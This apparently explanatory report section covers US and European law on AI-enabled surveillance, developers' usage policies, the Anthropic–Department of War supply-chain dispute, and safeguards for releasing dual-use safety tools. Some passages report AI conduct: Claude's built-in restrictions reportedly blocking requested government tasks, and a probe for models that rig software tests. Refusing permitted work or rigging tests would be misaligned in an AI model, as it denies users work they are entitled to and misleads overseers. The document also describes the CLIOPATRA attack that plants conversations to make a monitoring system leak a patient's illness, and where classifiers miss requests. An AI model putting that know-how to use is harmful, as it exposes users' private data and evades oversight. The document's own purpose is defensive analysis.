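In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires police to get a warrant. It does not restrict private companies. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some information they give a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial, a rule known as the third-party doctrine.

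In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine, holding 5–4 that police need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location records. The contents of messages have stronger protection than records about them. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant to make a provider hand over emails, which are no more private than chatbot conversations.

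These rules limit what the government can demand. A company that scans its users' messages on its own initiative is not carrying out a government search, even if it then calls the police. If the government ordered the scanning, the company might become the government's agent, and the user could challenge the search in court. This is one reason US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but not to look for it. A law that ordered AI companies to search for violent users would face the same problem.

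Agencies can also buy location histories, browsing records and other personal data from brokers, who get much of it from phone apps and advertising. Government lawyers have argued that *Carpenter* applies when an agency forces a company to hand over records, not when it buys what anyone else could buy. A report for the director of national intelligence, released in 2023, acknowledged that such data covers nearly everyone and can reveal intimate details.

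The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require the government to get a court order before buying records that it would need an order to obtain by other means. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. That month Congress also renewed Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages without a warrant, including those they exchange with Americans. An amendment that would have required a warrant to search the collection for Americans' messages failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The renewal lasted two years, so both proposals were open for debate again in 2026, though neither would stop a private company from profiling people.

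The United States has no general ban on manipulation like Europe's. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which would probably include the chatbot's lies about flights. The First Amendment protects political persuasion much more strongly than commercial speech.

### What developers forbid

AI companies can forbid uses that the law allows. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 closely follow the AI Act, banning emotion inference at work and in schools, crime prediction from profiling alone, and scoring people by their social behaviour. These policies apply worldwide, unlike the Act. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans tracking people's communications without consent, rating their trustworthiness without their knowledge or consent, and finding content for a government to censor. Google forbids tracking or monitoring people without consent, and requires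 human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid inferring sensitive information about people without the consent the law requires.

The companies' policies differ more on influencing people. OpenAI bans political campaigning altogether, whereas Anthropic bans deceptive political activity and the targeting of voters. All of them forbid fraud, but none forbids ordinary sales talk. Because the policies are written for customers, they don't stop a company from slanting its own chatbot's answers.

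A company can enforce a usage policy only if it can see what its customers do. OpenAI found the Chinese surveillance projects because it monitors ChatGPT. Meta cannot see what people do with Llama on their own machines, and the protest tool's code referred to a Llama model. Companies can also drop their commitments, as Google did in February 2025 with a public promise not to develop AI for surveillance that violates international norms. The people under surveillance can do little about any of this, because they are not parties to the contract between the company and its customer.

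### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) disputed whether a company may keep such limits when its customer is the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts in detail.

The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic let the department use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts.

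In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that AI allowed ways of watching Americans that lawmakers hadn't considered when they wrote the current laws. If an agency can lawfully buy data on millions of people and have a model read all of it, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out mass surveillance. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work in his public statement, which the forum post *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* reproduces.

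On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

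The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools within the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael also argued that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour, that it wanted a say in operational decisions, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, which could reasonably worry a commander. In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War (Wiley Connect, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

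OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February and added to it on 2 March, after criticism.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most national security uses allowed | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data |
| Department intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not excluded as such | Excluded without a new agreement |
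| Ability to check | Anthropic can't see the department's prompts | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own classifiers |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department shared OpenAI's commitment to preventing domestic surveillance. As written, OpenAI's limit is in some ways the stricter one, since it explicitly covers bought data and isn't restricted to "mass" surveillance. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original contract mentioned only "private information", which would not have ruled out data from brokers.

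The revised contract's wording has weaknesses, however. It says that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* asks what this means for Americans whose records are in a large dataset. An analyst looking for foreign spies might have a model search the location records of everyone in Washington, and could say that they did not intend to surveil Americans. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objects that the US government has long stretched what counts as legal to include mass surveillance programmes.

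OpenAI's classifiers are the same kind it uses to find dangerous ChatGPT users, but here they would protect the public from the government. They could probably detect a request to list everyone who attended a protest in Chicago. They would be less useful if an analyst pasted in a file of phone records and asked for a summary, because the request wouldn't show whose records they were or how the department got them.

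### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had used two laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department was using it. She also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say "we are very close here" on a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

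On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in the other case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might be unable to switch off an existing model, but it trains the new versions that the department will need. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

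The different definitions explain much of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts do disagree about the motive. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" implies deception, and that the law doesn't cover a contractor who openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning seems right, because although the department can always decline to buy a product, a label that also keeps the supplier out of other companies' military contracts makes it much more expensive for the supplier to refuse.

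Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The label under the second law stands until a court rules otherwise. Neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance of Americans with bought data would be legal.

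### An employer who scores messages for disloyalty

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has a language model read everyone's work messages and give each person a monthly disloyalty score. Managers see the worst scores and can refuse promotions or dismiss people.

In Germany, the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition probably wouldn't apply, because the model uses only text. It would apply if the company added software that judged people's tone of voice in calls. The Act's ban on social scoring might apply if the company treated people more harshly than their behavior warranted. The system would also count as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

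Data protection law is a bigger obstacle. Staff messages are bound to mention illnesses, politics and union business, and consent would rarely help, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. The company would struggle to show that it needs to read everything and that no milder method would work. If 25 employees were passing secrets to a competitor, and the model caught 20 of them but also flagged 5% of everyone else, about 249 of the people flagged would be innocent and only one in 13 would be guilty.

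The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a much simpler case in 2017. A Romanian company had dismissed an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, after reading messages he sent to his brother and fiancée from a work account. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian judges hadn't checked whether the company had told him in advance how closely it would monitor him. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, can block monitoring technology until the employer reaches an agreement with it. The disloyalty score would almost certainly be illegal, but a short search for a leaked document, limited to the people who had access to it, might be allowed.

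In most American states, the company could probably go ahead. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to private employers, and federal wiretapping law has exceptions for consent and for a company's own systems. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, which an employer can include in the paperwork for new staff. Employers can also dismiss most American employees without a good reason.

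Federal labour law still protects private-sector employees who discuss pay or organise a union, so the company could not lawfully dismiss someone whose score was high because of such messages. However, the employee would have to find out about the score and show that it caused the dismissal, which would be hard. From January 2027, California will require companies to give notice, and in some cases a way to opt out, when software largely replaces human judgement in employment decisions. A 1988 federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including any "similar device" for judging honesty. An employee could argue that the model is such a device, though the law was written with polygraphs in mind.

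The model's developer might also object. Anthropic's policy would forbid the score if the company kept it secret from its staff, but a line disclosing it in the employee handbook might satisfy the rule. If the developer refused, the company could download an open model and run the same instructions on its own computers.

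## Safeguards for publishing and using safety research

Laws and contracts mostly matter once someone is using a tool on people. The researchers who build the tool can act earlier by redesigning the study, withholding some of the results or limiting what the tool records. They can also prepare for its misuse.

### What biologists do

Biologists have had to judge dual-use research for much longer. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily might help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but it might also start one. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its rules for such work with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ or toxin more harmful in ways that could do serious damage to society. Research that might turn out that way can still get funding, but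 only after several checks:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could produce any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists treatment.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the same institution weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan for reducing the risks.
3. A single national board reviews the plan and advises the funding agency, if possible within 90 days.
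4. If the work later turns out to be of the banned kind, the scientist must stop at once and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy covers publication in much less detail, mainly advising journals to consider a stricter review.

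AI researchers could copy most of these steps, but they should also learn from the system's weaknesses. The funding ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and the policy allows purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security non-profit NTI, describes a similar gap in the rules for screening DNA orders. Rules tied to public money would miss even more in AI, because private companies build many of the most important tools.

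The policy is also vague. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules applied to a limited list of germs, while the new ones depend on what the research might lead to. This closes loopholes but makes it harder for scientists to know whether the rules cover their work. Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that these could be too loose or too strict. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 were still suspended in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

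The previous system had the opposite problem. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that the federal panel responsible for the riskiest experiments reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. A review board for AI research could be too strict or too lenient, so it should publish how many projects it approved, changed and stopped.

### Before the study

A team first has to decide whether to do the study, and whether a safer version would answer the same question. The team should write down its answers to the five questions about access, right answers, changing behaviour, added ability and who holds the tool. Someone with no stake in the results should read the answers and have the power to stop the study. The University of Zurich's ethics committee saw the plan for the secret Reddit experiment in advance, but its advice wasn't binding.

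Most safety projects should pass review quickly. For example, a probe that detects when a model is about to rig a software test is little use for spying on people. Other projects only need a design change. A team that wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse advice to poor people can test it on invented customers, without building anything that estimates real customers' income. Abandoning a study makes sense only if the tool would be useful mainly when applied to people and the team could get the safety benefit another way.

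A review that never changes a study is probably not working. It is also a bad sign when teams mention only far-fetched misuse. Naming the kind of company that might sell a tool to schools next year is more useful than writing that a dictator might abuse it.

AI conferences already ask for something like this, but usually when the work is finished. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), cited by Ball and Hackemann, found that most impact statements in papers for NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference, were superficial and covered benefits more than harms. Computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues (2023) agreed that they should think about unintended consequences but rarely did so, partly because their field rewards speed. The 2026 guidelines for ICML, another leading conference, let authors use a stock sentence if the effects of their work are well established.

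Ball and Hackemann want researchers to write more frankly about the risks. This is sensible, but authors have little reason to give reviewers arguments against their own paper. Conferences could help by asking narrower questions that are harder to answer with a stock sentence. A useful answer might be "An employer that already runs this model could use our probe to look for depressed staff at almost no extra cost."

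### Before publication

The team next has to decide what to release. The paper, code, training data and trained weights carry different risks, so the team can treat them differently.

| | What outsiders can check | What a misuser gets | Can the team reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything | A working tool | No |
| Paper and code, without data or weights | The reasoning, and the method on other data | Instructions, but must find data and train the tool | It can release more later |
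| Access for vetted users | Whatever the team lets them examine | Nothing, unless a vetted user leaks or misuses it | Yes, if the tool stays on the team's computers |

Data from real users can expose them, so a research team may have to keep it private even if the tool is harmless. Withholding the tool's weights helps protect new people it could be used on, but only if others can't easily rebuild it. Language models wrote the training conversations for the first dashboard of users' attributes, so anyone could make similar ones cheaply. The persuasion judge needed tens of thousands of conversations with real people, so keeping those records private would be a bigger obstacle to rebuilding it.

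When the team is unsure how much to release, it should start with less and add more later, because it can't recall a file that people have already downloaded.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes limiting some AI models' answers to vetted users. A classifier would sort each answer by subject, and the system would check whether the user had permission to see it. Everyday answers would need no permission. For advanced work on viruses or cyber security, a user would need a work email address and confirmation from their institution. The system would allow borderline answers but keep extra logs. The same arrangement could control access to a sensitive probe or dataset.

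Wybitul acknowledges that this would create privacy problems, unequal access and delays when the classifier is wrong. A scientist at a famous university could get permission easily, while an independent journalist investigating police surveillance might not get it. The system's record of who asked about sensitive subjects would also be a kind of surveillance.

Anthropic tried vetted access to a different kind of material in 2026. It let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only the grouped answers, never the conversations themselves. Anthropic could object to the results only to protect privacy, prevent misuse, keep its own secrets or correct mistakes, so the groups could publish findings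 that embarrassed it.

The process was slow and expensive, and some mistakes were hard to find. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably produced misleading groupings. Nobody could check this by reading the conversations. Anthropic also chose groups it already knew and trusted. This was reasonable for a first attempt, but vetted access will not provide much independent checking if companies only admit groups they already trust.

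### What operators learn about users

Once a tool is in use, the main decision is how much its operator can find out about individuals. Anthropic's Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, is designed to show what people use Claude for without showing who they are. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model notes the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out private details.
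2. Software puts similar conversations into groups, and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

An analyst might then learn that many people ask Claude to help them run a fantasy game, without learning who they are. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio sorted 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit using 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

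This design would miss a single dangerous user like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because it discards small groups. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding one extreme case.

Anthropic therefore also runs Clio in a different mode to look for misuse. This mode keeps small groups, leaves private information in the summaries, and lets a few authorised employees trace the results back to accounts. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. It also found that its classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs or with Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic does not automatically punish users based on these results.

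Clio's two modes use much the same software, so protection from the second depends on Anthropic's rules about who may run it and why. A government could run a similar system on its citizens' messages to see what they were starting to complain about. Clio cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, and at that rate ten million would cost less than $5,000. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the danger to civil liberties, and their precautions include access controls and limits on how long Anthropic keeps data.

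Even the research mode may leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of Clio and added conversations designed to make it reveal an artificial patient's illness. When the attacker already knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, this worked in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker was almost never wrong when it did. The attack worked less often when the system processed more conversations. Anthropic considers the attack impractical on the real system because an outsider would not know when a study was happening or what it was about. Annamalai and colleagues reply that someone connected with one of the outside research teams could know both.

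They want a formal guarantee of privacy. The usual one, called differential privacy, requires that

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, where $M$ is the system and $S$ is any set of possible results. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, adding someone's conversations can raise the chance of any result by at most about 11%, so an attacker learns very little about that person. Systems achieve this by adding random noise, which makes the results less detailed. Tamkin and colleagues decided that such a guarantee was too difficult to apply to Clio's written summaries. For health conversations, the loss of detail may be worth it.

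Another approach is to keep the conversations somewhere the AI company doesn't control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system for business customers that stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public testing in November and can find misuse spread over many requests. Storing conversations this way limits what Anthropic holds, but it doesn't protect employees from an employer who wants to read their conversations, because the employer controls the account.

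Private inference goes further than the other safeguards. In a common design, the user's device encrypts each message, and only a sealed-off part of the server can decrypt it and run the model. Constantin reports that Marlinspike, who objects to AI companies scoring all their users, says nobody but the user can read chats on his service Confer, including him.

An operator that can't read conversations will miss any abuse that shows only there, such as a planned shooting or a state's campaign against its critics. The operator could put a classifier inside the sealed part of the server to block a reply or show a helpline number without alerting anyone. This would catch some obvious requests, but not a harmful project spread over several accounts. Private inference also doesn't stop the operator from slanting the answers, because the operator can write a hidden instruction without reading anyone's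 messages.

The best design depends on what the chatbot is for. A service for people with depression should use private inference with a built-in helpline prompt, because its users have much to lose if someone reads their conversations, and most pose no danger to others. The case for monitoring that can connect requests over time is stronger for a model that can carry out serious cyber attacks.

### Rules for the people who run it

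Under any design, the operator needs rules for the information it keeps. The first is a purpose limit, which defines what the operator may use a score for. The limit should be narrow, because "safety" could cover anything from suicide prevention to finding union organisers. It also works better if the software enforces it, for example by keeping scores out of customer databases and away from the advertising department.

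Early deletion protects people from later uses of their data, but someone who wants to appeal needs the evidence. The operator can meet both needs by deleting scores within days if they led to no action, and keeping the rest until the deadline for an appeal has passed.

Access logs record which employees looked at whose data. They are useful only if someone outside the team reads them. An auditor doesn't have to read everything. If 1% of searches were improper, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be

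$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

so an auditor who finds none can be fairly confident that the true share is lower than 1%.

Operators should also tell users in advance what a system looks for, and notify them when a score leads to action against them. Notice can help people avoid detection, which can justify withholding the exact threshold, or delaying notice while the police deal with an emergency, but not keeping the whole system secret. An appeal should go to a person who didn't make the original decision and can reverse it. If appeals never succeed, the reviewer may be approving whatever the software decided. Few appeals may mean that people don't know they can appeal, so the operator should also recheck a random sample of cases.

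All this depends on the operator wanting to behave well. For companies and governments that don't, Ball and Hackemann recommend outside checks. They want independent auditors to be able to see how a company trained its model to behave, which would extend the disclosures to authorities that the EU's AI Act already requires. Because a company in another country can refuse, they also want standard censorship tests that don't need the company's help. Existing tests mostly cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese censorship or historical figures, and tests of political bias often only place models on a left-right scale. Ball and Hackemann want tests that cover politics around the world and detect authoritarian leanings.

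A censor could use such a test to find subjects that its model still discusses too freely. China already makes companies write thousands of test questions for this purpose, so publishing another set would help its censors little and everyone else a good deal. Ball and Hackemann's other main recommendation is to preserve competition, so that someone who finds that one chatbot avoids a subject can try another. This works best in countries where people have a choice, unlike China, where every legal chatbot has to follow the same rules.

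### After someone misuses the tool

A team that discovers misuse has to decide whom to tell, whether to withdraw the tool and what to publish. Biology's 24-hour rule is a good model for the first decision, since people can't protect themselves from misuse they haven't heard about. The team should tell the company whose model is involved, anyone else who has the tool and, where possible, the people affected.

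If the tool runs only on the team's computers, the team can cut off a misuser within minutes. Once people have downloaded the weights, withdrawing them stops only new users. Withdrawal may still be worthwhile, but the team shouldn't claim that it has solved the problem.

Publishing a case of misuse warns others but might also teach them how to repeat it. Anthropic handled this sensibly in its pilot with outside researchers, where some groups of conversations described misuse of Claude. It shared most of these groups but removed those that explained how users had bypassed its safeguards. It removed less than 5% of the groups and conversations in each study and told the researchers why.

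A team that first hears of misuse from a journalist needs a better way for people to report it. If the same misuse happens again with a different user, the team probably dealt with the first case without fixing the weakness that allowed it.

### The case against holding back

The most serious drawback of restrictions is that outsiders can't check what is withheld. Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio because it was the only system of its kind with strong privacy claims and enough documentation to copy. Other AI companies have similar systems that may be worse, but outsiders can't tell. Anthropic's openness led to criticism that more secretive companies avoided. Similarly, Garg could question the dashboard study's probes because he had its training conversations.

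Restrictions also do the least to stop the most powerful misusers. A government that can run its own language models can write a surveillance prompt in an afternoon and train a simple probe in a few days. Tamkin and colleagues give a similar reason for publishing Clio, noting that the techniques for grouping and summarising text were already widely available. Secrecy can make matters worse if only the company that runs a chatbot has the tool, because that company is also in the best position to use it on people.

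These arguments are convincing for publishing methods and error rates, which outside critics need most. They are weaker for data about real people, because publishing it can harm someone directly whether or not a government could have built the tool anyway. They also don't account for small misusers, such as an abusive husband or a struggling loan company, who won't train a probe but might use one they can download.

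### A worked review: detecting distress

In a hypothetical case, a university team has trained a linear probe to detect when a chatbot user is in emotional distress, so that the chatbot can respond with more care. The probe reads the activations of an open model with eight billion parameters. The team trained it on 20,000 real conversations from 600 volunteers, who also filled in a questionnaire about how they felt. The team wants to publish the paper, the code, the probe's weights and all the conversations.

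If the team only wanted to know how chatbots affect people's feelings, it wouldn't need to score individuals. The Oxford group in Anthropic's pilot studied this with grouped results and found that people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. But a chatbot that responds to distress has to detect it in the person it is talking to, so the reviewer accepts the need for a probe and goes through the five questions.

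The probe needs the model's activations, which anyone can get by downloading and running the model. An employer could run staff emails through the model and apply the probe to the resulting activations, although the team has tested the probe only on chatbot conversations.

*Known right answers.* The questionnaires provide a reasonable check on the probe, which catches 90% of conversations with distressed users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 2% of all conversations involve someone in distress, then out of 10,000 it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 490, so about 27% of its flags are correct. That is good enough for making a reply gentler, since little harm is done if the user turns out to be fine, but far too low for warning an employer or an insurer. The reviewer also asks whether the questionnaire let people say that nothing was wrong, because Anthropic found that Claude will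 find a problem in every conversation if it has to name one.

A gambling website could use the probe's score to decide when to offer a lonely customer a free bet, even though the probe itself only takes measurements. Someone might also use the probe's weights as a steering direction to make a chatbot ignore distress.

The team compares the probe with an ordinary language model instructed to look for distress, which catches 85% of cases at the same false positive rate. The probe is therefore only slightly more accurate, but it is much cheaper for a company that already runs the probed model. An employer with 500 staff would gain almost nothing from it, while a chatbot company with millions of users would gain a lot and could use it to help or exploit them.

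The company holds the score and users can't see it, so they can't object to it unless the company tells them. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions probably would not help, because the probe uses only text. European data protection law would probably treat the score as health information, which would give users in Europe more protection than most Americans have.

The reviewer approves the paper, the code and the full error rates. Other researchers can use these to check the work, and the error rates show potential buyers how often the probe is wrong.

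She rejects releasing the conversations. Removing the volunteers' names would not be enough, since language models can sometimes work out who gave an anonymised interview. Volunteers in distress have probably also written about relatives who never agreed to take part. The team can instead publish artificial conversations and let outsiders send in probes, which the team would test on the real conversations, returning only the scores. This is slower than a download, but it allows independent checking.

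The hardest decision is whether to publish the probe's weights. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on crude artificial prompts did much worse on natural conversations, so someone who rebuilt this probe from artificial data would probably get a worse one. But the weights are only a few thousand numbers, and a determined company could train a good probe on its own users' conversations. Withholding the weights would therefore stop mostly small or careless misusers, and only for a while.

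The reviewer decides on vetted access for one year. Researchers can use the probe on the team's computers. Chatbot companies need their own copy, which the team can't take back, so it has to rely on a contract. Each company must agree to use the score only to choose a better reply, delete it when the conversation ends, tell users about it and let them turn it off. It may not use the score for advertising, prices, jobs or insurance, and it must let an outside auditor check the logs. If a company breaks these terms, the team will end the agreement, demand that the company delete its copy, and tell the public.

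After a year, the team will compare its probe with the best one that anyone can download. If the two are about equally good, the team should release its probe's weights, because withholding them would then mainly inconvenience honest researchers.

If the team had used only artificial conversations from the start, the reviewer would probably have approved a full release, since there would be no volunteers to protect and others could easily rebuild the probe. She would have been much more cautious if the language model had caught only 40% of distressed users while the probe caught 90%, because the probe would then be detecting distress that people had not put into words and that some of them were trying to hide.
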